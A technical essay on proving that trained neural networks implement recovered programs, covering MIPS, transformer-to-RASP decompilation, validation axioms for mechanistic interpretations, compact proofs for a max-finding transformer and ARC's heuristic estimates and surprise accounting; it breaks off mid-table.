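Earlier research faced the same gap between a program and a network. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used L*, an algorithm that learns a finite state machine through two kinds of query. They answered membership queries, which ask whether the machine should accept a particular input, by running the network. They answered equivalence queries, which ask whether the machine proposed so far is right on every input, by comparing it with a finite simplification of the network. This comparison is a good way to find mistakes, but it can prove that the machine matches the network only if the simplification is exact.

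MIPS describes states with formulas instead of listing them, which can save much space. If each input can take 100 values, a machine that adds up the last five inputs would have to list 100 million states to remember the previous four. But finding a formula doesn't answer the equivalence query.

For a network whose hidden states cluster, it's possible to say what an answer would require. The argument below isn't in the MIPS paper. Give each state of the program a centre, such as the average of its cluster, and suppose that the network's update has two properties:

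- If it starts exactly at a centre, it lands within e of the centre for the program's next state.
- If it starts from two points near the same centre and receives the same input, the results are at most L times as far apart as the starting points were.

Let d_i be the distance between the network's hidden state after i steps and the correct centre. Then

d_i ≤ L d_{i−1} + e,

because the update stretches the old error by at most L and adds at most e. If the network starts at a centre, the error after n steps is at most e(1 + L + … + L^(n−1)). When L is below 1, this sum never exceeds e/(1 − L), so the hidden state stays within that radius for ever. The two properties have to hold throughout the radius, and the readout has to give the right answer everywhere in it. MIPS starts its networks with a memory of zeros, so that point has to lie within the radius too.

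With e = 0.01, the limits on the error are:

| Steps | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 19 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

If a stored bit survives errors below 0.5, all three networks are safe on 10-bit inputs, but only the first is safe on inputs of every length. These limits are worst-case, so a network with L of 1 or more may still be correct, but this argument can't prove it.

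Some tasks require L to be at least 1. For example, a network that keeps a running total has to keep different totals distinct indefinitely, so it can't shrink its errors either. The test loss that Michaud and colleagues list for their running-total network corresponds to a typical error of about 0.00035. If a constant error at each step caused this, the answer would be wrong after roughly 9,000 steps.

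Addition doesn't have this problem, because the carry is always 0 or 1 and a network can pull it back towards those values. Whether a trained network does so is another matter. Consider a small adder built by hand. Let T be the stored carry plus the two input bits, and let the network compute

new carry = ReLU(T − 1) − ReLU(T − 2)

output = T − 2 × new carry.

These formulas reproduce the table exactly. If training had left the thresholds at 0.99 and 1.99 instead of 1 and 2, the new carry would be 0.01 higher than the old one whenever the carry should be 0 and exactly one input bit is 1. At the kth such position in a row, counting from the ones place, the output would be 0.99 − 0.01k instead of 1. At the tenth position it would be 0.89, which still rounds to 1, but by the fiftieth it would be 0.49, which rounds to 0.

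This network passes an exhaustive test on 10-bit numbers, and the program recovered from it would be correct at every length, but the network fails on some pairs of 50-bit numbers. Random testing would almost certainly miss the failure, because it occurs only when the two numbers differ in all fifty bits, which happens in about one in 10^15 random pairs.

Different weights solve the problem. If the new carry is 2 ReLU(T − 1.25) − 2 ReLU(T − 1.75), any error below 0.25 in the old carry disappears at the next step, so L is 0 for the carry. (Yang, Chiang and colleagues used the same kind of rounding layer for transformers.) The two designs give identical answers on exact bits, so a perfect test score can't distinguish them.

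The paper lists the adder's test loss as 0, but this also leaves open whether the network is exactly discrete or only very close. The loss is ½ log(1 + error²), and in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual choice for training, 1 + error² rounds to 1, and the loss to 0, whenever the error is below about 0.00024.

A verifier can find out by examining the update itself. The adder has four centres and four input pairs, so 16 cases cover every step at every length. In each case, the verifier has to show that the update sends a small region around one centre into the region around the next, allowing for rounding error. Four ReLUs have at most 16 combinations of active and inactive, so there are at most 256 small linear problems to solve. Tools that settle ACAS Xu queries on 300 ReLUs should solve these easily.

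The recovered program supplies the regions and specifies where the update must send each one. Without it, a general-purpose verifier would have to copy the update once for every position in the input, and its proof would only cover inputs up to some fixed length. Together with the proof of the program, the 16 checks would show that the network adds correctly at every length. Michaud and colleagues proved only that the program is correct.

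### Proofs about ordinary code are getting cheaper

The Dafny proof was done by hand in 2024, and Michaud and colleagues wrote that this work should ideally be automatic. AI can now do this kind of work on a far larger scale, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Anthropic's model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reported that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

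The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs to check for crashes. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the method automatically converts such a test into a claim about every input of up to 64 MB, which Claude then proves. A typical proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions is about 600,000 lines long. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

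According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover 239 entry points and show that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, in a modelled RISC-V and Linux environment. This is narrower than full correctness, because a library could meet that specification and still return wrong answers.

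AI has produced proofs of full correctness for textbook algorithms, which are closer to what MIPS recovers. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (RiSE MSR, 2026) describes how AI agents, overseen mainly by one Microsoft researcher, wrote over 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs in a few weeks, covering around 50 data structures and algorithms from a standard textbook. Specifications for small problems are also becoming easier to obtain. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a Lean benchmark.

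Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove and which model of the system to prove it about. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, but the adder supports their argument. An AI could probably now produce the Dafny proof with little help and extend it to any length. The 16 checks on the network's update are separate from that proof. Proving that the compiled code running the network never crashes wouldn't replace them, because the network's carry could drift from 0 to 0.5 without causing a crash.

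## Programs read off ordinary trained transformers

MIPS looks for clusters in the hidden state of a recurrent network. A transformer has no single memory that it updates step by step, so extracting a program from it requires a different method. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, by Xinting Huang, Aleksandra Bakalova and colleagues (2026), presents a method for small transformers that share the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers first rewrite the whole network as a very long program, then delete and simplify lines until a person can read the rest. They prove a theorem about the rewriting but only measure how well the shortened program matches the network.

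### An exact translation

The target language, D-RASP, is a dialect of RASP that keeps softmax attention, so the translation doesn't have to treat soft attention as hard attention. A program starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. It then uses RASP's three operations, except that select scores each pair of positions and aggregate takes a weighted average. A fourth operation, project, turns a variable into scores for the possible answers.

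The translation relies on each transformer layer adding its results to a running total. The total at each position starts as t + p, where t depends on the token and p on the position. An attention head scores two positions by multiplying a quantity computed from one position's total by a quantity computed from the other's. Multiplying the two sums gives four products (token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position), and each product becomes a select line. The head's output is a weighted average of t + p, which splits into an average of t and an average of p. A feed-forward layer becomes one elementwise operation that takes every variable so far as input. The same procedure works for the next layer.

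Layer normalisation doesn't fit this scheme because it divides the running total by its standard deviation, which depends on all the parts at once. Huang and colleagues replace the standard deviation with a constant, which makes the step linear. They prove that a transformer with linear normalisation computes exactly the same function as its D-RASP program.

The theorem therefore applies to a modified network. In the original, the standard deviation still varies with the input. Huang and colleagues accept the modification if a version with linear normalisation matches the original's answers on at least 90% of sampled inputs.

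The exact program is also far too long to read. By the researchers' count, a network with one layer and four heads becomes 56 lines, and one with four layers and four heads per layer becomes 16,201,616. In the larger network, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20,000. Each head needs a select line for every pair of variables it receives, so the last layer, which receives 2,000 variables, accounts for about 16 million lines. A fifth layer would bring the total to about 1.6 billion.

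These counts are based on splitting each feed-forward layer into a separate function for each variable it reads. The researchers have to fit those functions to the network's behaviour, so the theorem doesn't cover this split. Their formula gives 331,700 lines for the four-layer network if the feed-forward layers are left whole.

### From 16 million lines to three

The four-layer network reads a string of letters and must name the most frequent one. To shorten its program, Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection. They train the gates to close as often as possible while keeping the output probabilities near the original network's. A closed gate replaces a variable with a constant, which is also learned in training. To avoid writing out all 16 million lines, the researchers first prune whole connections between components, then expand the remaining ones into separate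 paths and prune again.

Next, they try to replace each remaining table of learned numbers with a simple pattern from a small library. They keep the replacement if agreement with the original network stays at or above 95% of its level after pruning. In simplified notation, the result for the four-layer network is:

```
share  = aggregate(everything so far, token)
score  = project(share, 10000 × identity)
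answer = softmax(score)
```

Suppose the input is "obro", with a marker before it and another after it. At the second marker, the network has read six symbols. The first line gives o a share of 2/6 and b, r and each marker a share of 1/6. The second line multiplies each letter's share by 10,000 and ignores the markers, so o scores about 3,333, b and r score about 1,667 each, and the answer is o.

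This program is easy to prove correct. If one letter in a string of n letters is more frequent than any other, its share exceeds every other letter's by at least 1/(n + 2), so it gets the highest score at every length. The evidence about the network is weaker. On sampled inputs, the four-layer network agreed with the pruned program 98% of the time and with the final program 100%, rounded to the nearest percent. The one-layer network yielded an equivalent program, with corresponding agreement rates of 98% and 99%.

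The exact translation suggests how a proof about the network might work, although Huang and colleagues don't attempt one. The deleted lines are explicit functions of the input, so a verifier could try to bound how much they can change any score. If every score changes by less than half the margin, the network and the short program must agree. The bound would also have to cover the change to layer normalisation.

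Long strings make this harder because the margin can shrink in proportion to 1/n. Suppose a string of 150 letters contains 50 o's and 49 b's. If the network's learned table gave b 3% more weight than o, b would score 50.47 against 50 for o, and the network would give the wrong answer.

Simplification can also damage a program. Substituting library patterns reduced agreement from 92% to 80% for a network that finds the majority bit in three interleaved strings, and from 94% to 86% for a counting network. These two were exceptions, and average agreement across the decompiled networks stayed at 95%. But the library replaced only 34% of select operations, 30% of project operations and 19% of elementwise operations. The researchers interpret the remaining operations by inspecting their numbers or looking at sample inputs and outputs. A proof about a program that contains any of these operations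 would have to handle the learned numbers.

### Which networks yield a short program

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths from 51 to 150. They then looked for a program that matched each network on random inputs of up to 150 symbols. They called decompilation successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program gave the same answer as the network at every position that counts towards the task.

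The algorithmic tasks included sorting, counting and copying. In the formal-language tasks, the network had to predict which symbols could come next, for instance in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. In the table, a task is length-generalising if at least one of its networks still worked on the longer inputs.

| Tasks | Total | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, length-generalising | 8 | 8 |
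| Algorithmic, not length-generalising | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, length-generalising | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, not length-generalising | 3 | 0 |

Binary addition was one of the failures. The best transformer got only 50% of sums right even at the lengths it was trained on, whereas the recurrent adder that MIPS analysed had a perfect test score.

The method failed to extract programs for five languages on which the networks generalised to longer strings, and in all five cases the networks depended on ordinary layer normalisation. One of these languages is the set of strings without three zeros in a row, which a four-state machine can recognise. The method can therefore fail even when a task has a tiny program and the network performs it well.

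The link between generalising and yielding a program is strong but not exact. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed. Of these 80 networks, 56 yielded programs and 56 generalised to the longest inputs, but at least three networks in each group were not in the other.

High accuracy at the training lengths did not reliably show whether a network could be decompiled or which program it had learned. After 1,400 training steps, one copying network was 99.9% accurate on inputs of up to 50 symbols, but the method could not decompile it then, though it could at the end of training. In another copying task, the researchers extracted two different programs from one training run. The earlier program added two attention scores to find a matching pair of symbols, while the later one first combined three symbols into a single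 variable. Their accuracy was nearly the same, but a proof that followed the structure of the earlier program would not fit the later network.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, because its training data are so varied. They think the model might contain short programs for particular tasks, but they haven't tested this.

### A transformer that solves logic puzzles

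*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes axioms that test whether a program matches a network's internal steps as well as its final answers, because agreement on the answers doesn't establish agreement on the steps. The idea comes from abstract interpretation, which analyses software by tracking simplified values instead of exact ones, as interval arithmetic does.

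The axioms use two translations. One turns the network's internal values into the symbols that the recovered program uses, and the other turns symbols back into internal values. There are four axioms:

- **Prefix equivalence:** run the program from the start to some step, and its symbols should match the network's translated values there.
- **Component equivalence:** give a single step of the program the network's own translated values, and its result should match the network's next state.
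- **Prefix replaceability:** run the program up to some step, translate the result back and let the network finish. The final answer should not change.
- **Component replaceability:** replace only one step of the network in this way, and again the final answer should not change.

These axioms only require each condition to hold with probability at least 1 − ε on a stated distribution of inputs, whereas a sound analysis in ordinary abstract interpretation has to cover every possible run.

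Palumbo and colleagues tested them on a two-layer transformer for 2-SAT, a version of 3-SAT with two parts per clause. Each formula, such as "(a or b) and (b or not c) and ...", had ten clauses and up to five variables. The network had to determine whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true, and it was 99.76% accurate on test data.

The recovered algorithm has three steps. The first layer collects the two parts of each clause and stores them at the position of the second part. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 feed-forward neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. This brute-force approach is feasible because five variables have only 32 assignments. Finally, the network answers "satisfiable" if any one of these neurons is strongly active, which amounts to a logical OR.

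The researchers described the neurons in two ways. In the simple version, a neuron switches on if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The detailed version uses decision trees, which can also represent cases where a satisfying assignment makes a neuron less active. The table gives 95% upper limits on the error rates for individual steps.

| Step | Internal states differ | Final answer changes after replacement |
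|---|---|---|
| Parse the clauses | 0.0037% | 4.2% |
| Evaluate assignments (detailed) | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Evaluate assignments (simple) | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Combine with OR | 0.43% | 0.43% |

For the parsing step, the symbols matched on every test formula, but replacing the network's values with the program's version changed up to 4.2% of the answers. The translation into symbols picks the closest clause and discards small differences, but those differences can still affect the rest of the network. The replacement also substitutes an average for the network's values at other positions, including the position where the network gives its answer.

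The detailed description of the neurons predicted their states better than the simple description did, but it predicted the final answer less well. Run from start to finish, the program disagreed with the network on at most 1.3% of formulas with the detailed description and 0.29% with the simple one. Testing only the final answers would therefore have favored the simple description, even though it was less accurate about the neurons.

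Treating the neurons as bits also loses information. Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as on if its value exceeds 0.5, but translate "on" back into the number 2. Without this boost, the replacement changed up to 25% of final answers with the detailed version and 13.5% with the simple one. A proof that treated each neuron as a bit would have to account for how strongly it is on.

Testing each step separately is not enough, because errors can compound. If each of k steps fails on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the whole chain fails on at most a fraction kε. With 20 steps and an error rate of 5% each, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The axioms therefore also require testing the program from its first step.

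Palumbo and colleagues also used the solver Z3 to check whether their descriptions of the neurons could correctly evaluate all 2-SAT formulas. That check applies to the recovered program, while the evidence that the network implements that program comes from samples.

### What agreement on samples supports

Suppose a network and a program disagree on a fraction p of the inputs in some distribution. The chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent samples is

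(1 − p)^n.

This equals 0.05 when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n for large n. So if we find no disagreement in n samples, we can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is at most about 3/n. For example, Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatch in 80,000 test formulas, so the table gives a bound of 0.0037% (3/80,000 is 0.00375%).

For n = 10,000, the limit is 0.03%, or about one input in 3,300. If the true rate were higher, 10,000 matches in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. This is useful evidence about average behaviour, but there could still be many failures.

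The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample. For example, half of the 2-SAT test formulas were satisfiable by design, so the measured rates may not hold for a different mix. The limit is also weaker for any subgroup. If 10,000 samples are spread evenly over lengths from 1 to 150, each length gets about 67. Finding no disagreements among those 67 limits the disagreement rate at that length only to about 4%.

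Random sampling can bound how common bad inputs are, but it doesn't measure how hard they are for an opponent to find. A sample of 10,000 random pairs would almost certainly miss the failures of the hand-built adder with the drifting carry, but someone who understands the flaw can immediately choose an input that triggers one.

Tests on short inputs, however many are run, also don't show how a network will perform on longer ones. One of Huang and colleagues' copying networks was 100% accurate on inputs of up to 50 symbols, 8.3% accurate from 51 to 100, and 0% accurate from 101 to 150.

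The same problem may arise beyond 150 symbols. The program recovered for brackets nested at most two deep matched its network perfectly on the sampled inputs, but its attention weights opening and closing brackets unequally. Huang and colleagues note that this kind of imbalance may cause errors on longer strings. Like the adder's drifting carry, a small error for each pair of brackets can add up until the answer changes.

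When a task has a complete specification, checking a network's agreement with a recovered program on sampled inputs may add little to testing the network directly. The program recovered for sorting was right on about 90% of inputs and agreed with its network on about 90%, while the network was at least 97.8% accurate in every range of lengths tested. Because the program is less accurate than the network, it can't support a stronger claim about the network's accuracy than direct testing does. It is useful instead as a guide to what a proof would need to establish.

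Palumbo and colleagues take one step towards such a proof. For the first layer of the 2-SAT network, they use the weights to calculate the least attention that the second part of a clause can pay to the first, whatever the formula. They combine the lowest score that the first part can receive with the highest scores that the other positions can receive. Suppose these were 8 for the first part and 1 for each of at most 40 other positions. The first part would then always get at least

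e^8 / (e^8 + 40e),

or about 96% of the attention. Ten clauses on five variables can be written in about 10^19 ways, even if the two parts of each clause must involve different variables. A calculation like this covers all of them without running the network on any. It limits only one attention pattern, however, and a proof about the network's answer would have to carry such limits through every later step.

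## A transformer that finds the largest number

Palumbo and colleagues proved bounds on a single attention pattern that hold for every possible formula. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of bound to the final answer of a simpler transformer, which reads four numbers and has to name the largest. They worked out how the network does this and used that knowledge to prove that it answers correctly on at least a certain share of inputs. The proofs are compact, meaning they take much less computation than running the network on every input. They also apply directly to the trained network, so no one has to prove that it is equivalent to a separate program.

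### Attend to large numbers, then copy

Each input consists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The network has one attention layer with a single head, no feed-forward layer, no layer normalisation, and about 8,300 weights. At the last position it computes a score for each of the 64 possible answers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random inputs, or about 2.3% of the total. The networks' average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%.

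Because the network is so simple, its behaviour comes down to three tables of 64 rows and 64 columns, which follow directly from the weights:

- The attention table gives the score that the last position assigns to each number it might read, before softmax.
- The copying table gives the amount that reading a number adds to each answer's score.
- The direct table gives the amount that the last number adds to each answer's score without passing through the attention head.

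Small corrections for position come on top of these.

In the attention table, the score hardly depends on the last number, but it rises steadily with the number being read. In the copying table, reading a number mostly raises the score of that number, which ends up about 21.7 above the others on average. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this rarely matters because only 2,401 of the 16.8 million inputs have all four numbers below 7. When the researchers set the position corrections for attention to zero, average accuracy stayed at 99.93%. The recovered program therefore attends more to larger numbers, then copies what it attends to.

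### Attention that is far from hard

A discrete version of this program would read only the largest number. The trained networks do something much softer. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by 1.236 on average, so softmax multiplies its weight by e^1.236, or about 3.44. If the maximum sits beside three copies of the next-lower number, it gets

3.44 / (3.44 + 3),

or about 53% of the attention. Its share grows quickly as the other numbers get smaller:

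| Gap between the maximum and three equal lower numbers | Attention on the maximum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 4 | 98% |

At a gap of 1, the network can still answer correctly, but only by a small margin. If copying adds exactly 21.7 to the number being read, the maximum gains 53% of that and the next-lower number gains 47%, a difference of about 1.5. The direct table can contribute differences of a similar size, so a proof has to account for it.

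With a fifth position, this network would fail on some inputs. Four copies of the next-lower number would together get 54% of the attention, and the network would output that number instead of the largest. The program "find the largest number and copy it" is correct at every length, but these weights implement it only for short inputs. The network accepts exactly four numbers, so a proof about all 16.8 million possible inputs covers every case.

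### A computation that can't overstate accuracy

Each proof has two parts. The first is a computation, C, that takes the network's weights and returns a number. The second is a theorem, Q, that for any weights in this architecture, this number is at most the network's true accuracy. Running C on a trained network therefore gives a lower bound on how often that network is right.

Gross and colleagues proved Q by hand in ordinary mathematical prose, though they only sketched the proof for some of the computations that need fewer operations. A computer then ran C on each network. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in C, because the theorem is short by comparison and the same for every network. The paper doesn't include a record of these runs, so confirming a bound requires running the code again.

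C can take almost no compute if it always returns 0, but then the theorem is trivially true and the bound is vacuous. Running the network on every input gives an exact bound but can take a great deal of compute. The useful computations fall between these extremes, and they all have to account for the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out.

Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by removing the parts of the network it doesn't cover, for example by setting them to zero, and checking whether the network still works. That isn't enough for a proof, since the real values aren't zero. Gross and colleagues instead replace the unexplained parts with whichever values would do the most damage. This applies the margin lemma, with the tolerance e calculated from the weights. If the explained parts don't give the right answer a lead of more than 2e, C has to count the input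 as an error even if the network gets it right.

The final bound is an average-case claim, but C builds it from worst-case ones by finding groups of inputs on which the network can't be wrong and adding up their sizes. A user can also check whether a particular input belongs to one of these groups.

The theorem is about exact real numbers, but both C and the network run in floating-point arithmetic, which can make a proof unsound. Gross and colleagues say the proof still needs a bound on the rounding error in C and a bound on how much rounding changes the network's accuracy. They left both to future work and expected existing tools to handle them.

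### Checking triples instead of whole inputs

The most successful compact proof rests on a property of weighted averages. Pick a wrong answer. For each number in the input, let v be the amount by which reading it raises the wrong answer's score above the right one's, and let w be its weight before softmax divides by the total. The attention head then favours the wrong answer by

(sum of w × v) / (sum of w).

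The right answer wins if this is negative, leaving aside the direct table for the moment.

Suppose two positions already hold the maximum and the last number, with a total weight of 4 and an average v of −10, so they contribute −40 to the top of the fraction and 4 to the bottom. The two remaining positions can each hold x, with w = 1 and v = 10, or y, with w = 2 and v = 6.

| Remaining positions | Fraction | Result |
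|---|---|---|
| x and x | (−40 + 10 + 10) / (4 + 1 + 1) | −3.33 |
| y and y | (−40 + 12 + 12) / (4 + 2 + 2) | −2.00 |
| x and y | (−40 + 10 + 12) / (4 + 1 + 2) | −2.57 |

The last fraction's numerator is the average of the other two numerators, and its denominator is the average of the other two denominators, so the fraction always lies between the other two. So if the network is right with two x's and with two y's, it is also right with one of each. Gross and colleagues proved a more general version in which some positions receive more attention than others.

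Applying this repeatedly means C only has to examine inputs with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. There are 87,360 ways to choose these three if the third is below the maximum. For each choice, there are at most three possible counts of the third number. The order of the numbers makes a small difference, so C tries the two extreme orders and adds the worst possible position correction.

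Each check then covers many inputs. Consider inputs whose last number is 20 and whose first three are the maximum, 50, and two smaller numbers, in any order. There are 3 × 50² = 7,500 of these. If C tries each of the 50 smaller numbers in both places at once and 45 pass, the network is correct for any pair drawn from those 45, so 50 checks certify 3 × 45² = 6,075 inputs. C would count the other 1,425 as errors, although the network may answer many of them correctly.

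Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of operations it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It took about 2^25 operations and proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. They estimate that running every input would take 2^47 operations. That looks too high, because 2^24 inputs at roughly 2^16 operations each come to 2^40, but even 2^40 is more than 30,000 times the number of operations in the cubic proof.

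For four numbers, anyone can run every input and get the exact accuracy. The cubic proof is more valuable for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, and proved average accuracies of at least 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, each in under two minutes. With 20 numbers there are about 10^36 inputs, far too many to run. Those networks were right on about 99.5% of sampled inputs, so the proven minimum is about 11 percentage points below the sampled accuracy.

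### Cheaper proofs and weaker bounds

To run in less than cubic time, C has to avoid checking three numbers together. It can group all the numbers that are at least some gap below the maximum, then assume that they draw as much attention as the most distracting of them and do as much harm as the most harmful, even if those are different numbers. This assumption is crude, but when the gap is 4, the maximum gets about 98% of the attention anyway. Finding the smallest gap that works in each case is slow, but the proof only has to store the gaps and confirm that they work. In the network the researchers studied most closely, the gaps were usually between 1 and 5, and relying on them left about 6.9% of inputs uncovered by the proof.

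Another loss comes from adding worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose one quantity, f, depends on x and y, another, g, depends on y and z, and we want the smallest possible value of f + g. With 64 values for each variable, there are 262,144 combinations of all three but only 8,192 entries in the two tables. A small example has two values for each variable:

| | f at x = 1 | f at x = 2 | g at z = 1 | g at z = 2 |
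|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 10 | 11 | −10 | −9 |
| y = 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The true minimum of f + g is 0. Adding the separate minimums gives 0 + (−10) = −10, which is a valid lower bound but a poor one, because it uses y = 2 for f and y = 1 for g.

To fix this, we can split f into its average over x and the difference from that average. The averages are 10.5 for y = 1 and 0.5 for y = 2. Adding them to g gives a minimum of 0.5, and the differences are never below −0.5. The new bound is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is exact here, and we still never have to consider all three variables together. Gross and colleagues call this the mean+diff trick. It works well when f changes a lot with y but little with x, and we can identify such quantities by understanding the network.

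The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on every network. The table gives averages for some of them.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, attention table approximated | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, direct table approximated | 2^21 | 63.3% |
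| The same with a cruder error bound | 2^21 | 0.0003% |
| Cheapest treatment of both tables | 2^21 | 28.3% |

All of these bounds are true, and they all apply to networks whose accuracy averages more than 99.9%. The bound of 0.0003% guarantees correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

The sub-cubic proof takes one-sixteenth as much computation as the cubic proof, but its bound is 25 percentage points lower. The later variants save no further computation at this network size, but parts of their calculation grow more slowly as the network gets larger. The copying table remains a bottleneck. Gross and colleagues couldn't find a way to handle it with less computation, partly because they didn't understand how the weights produce it.

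They found that more faithful explanations gave better bounds for the same amount of computation. Some of the sub-cubic proofs approximate the attention table with a single pattern that rises with the number being read. Networks in which this pattern was more dominant tended to get higher bounds. For one kind of proof, the strength of the pattern accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds. This supports using the bounds to grade explanations, although the evidence comes from one task and one architecture.

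### Why small errors compound

The attention table is the product of four matrices. Two are 64 by 32 and represent the numbers, and two are 32 by 32 and belong to the attention head. One matrix of each kind is transposed in the product. The proofs that need the least computation split each matrix into a simple pattern and a remainder, multiply only the patterns, and try to bound the effect of the remainders.

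Multiplying a row of remainders (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) by a column (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) gives 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. If we know only that every entry has size 0.1, we have to allow for all four products having the same sign, which would give a total of size 0.04.

The problem gets worse with every additional matrix. When four matrices are multiplied along inner dimensions of size 32, each entry of the result is a sum of 32^3, or 32,768, products. If every entry of the remainders has size 0.1, each product has size 0.0001. If the products all have the same sign, they add up to about 3.3. If their signs are random, most of them cancel and the total is typically about 0.018. The worst case is about 181 times larger, and no proof can rule it out without more information about the signs.

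Gross and colleagues measured this effect in one trained network. After they removed the main patterns, the remainders contributed a difference of at most 1.85 between any two entries in a row of the attention table. On the same scale, moving from one number to the next changes the attention score by about 7, so the actual error is about a quarter of a step. The provable bounds are much larger:

| Method | Bound | Steps |
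|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four remainders (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Best method that avoids multiplying out all four | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest stretch of the whole product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest stretch of each factor, multiplied together | 43 | 6 |
| Row differences, carried through one factor at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Overall size of each factor, multiplied together | 2,732 | 390 |

Here "stretch" means the most a matrix can lengthen a vector, and "overall size" means the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Only 63 steps separate 0 from 63, so the last bound is about six times the full range of the attention scores.

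These differences affect the final result. In the same network, with a low-compute treatment of the direct table, the researchers proved an accuracy of 63.5% using their better method for the attention remainders, but only 29.3% when they carried row differences through one factor at a time.

In a network this small, one can multiply the matrices directly. Deeper networks have nonlinear steps between their layers, so there is often no single product to compute. Gross and colleagues suspect that even when small errors don't build up across layers, in many cases there is no short explanation of why.

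The remainders weren't entirely random, though they looked like noise. When the researchers replaced them with random numbers of similar sizes, the largest difference was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher. They thought this might be because training allows larger errors for large numbers, which usually have more space below them.

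### Estimating the error instead of bounding it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, funded this work and published a response alongside it, *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. ARC welcomes the result that shorter proofs need more insight, but argues that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof has to assume the worst case for it.

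Ruling out the worst case often means proving that something has no hidden pattern, which is very difficult. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. Most mathematicians expect this to be true because they know of no reason for one digit to appear more often than another.

ARC proposes to reason about networks in the same way. A heuristic explanation treats parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and gives a best guess on that basis. For the sum of 32,768 products, the guess would be 0, give or take about 0.018, while the worst case is 3.3. Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, applied this approach to the network that finds the largest number. Wu's explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the resulting estimates are much closer to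 the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

The drawback is that the estimate may be too high or too low. An estimate of 99.9% may have to change when someone notices a new pattern in the network, but a lower bound of 95.3% stays true regardless of later discoveries. In the network with the attention error of 1.85, treating the remainders as random would have predicted about 1.31. That mistake is harmless compared with a step of 7, but the method doesn't guarantee that such mistakes will be small. Like other average-case claims, the estimate also guarantees nothing about any particular input. Someone who designs the weights can also deliberately give all 32,768 products the same sign. A worst-case bound already covers that case, while the estimate stays near 0 until someone finds the pattern.

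### Measuring an explanation in bits

A proof has a length and a bound, which are hard to trade off because they have different units. ARC's alternative, surprise accounting, measures both the explanation and what it leaves unexplained in bits. An event with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The total is the surprise in the explanation (how many of the observed facts it relies on could have been otherwise) plus the surprise that remains once we accept the explanation.

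ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates in which two halves read the same eight input bits and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" on all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output was just as likely to be "false", so the surprise is 256 bits.

The first thing to notice is that the final gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three of its four possible inputs. Noticing this costs one bit, since the gate could have been an AND. Each "true" output is now less surprising, at log2(4/3) bits, or about 0.415. Further observations continue the table:

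| What the explanation has noticed | Explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
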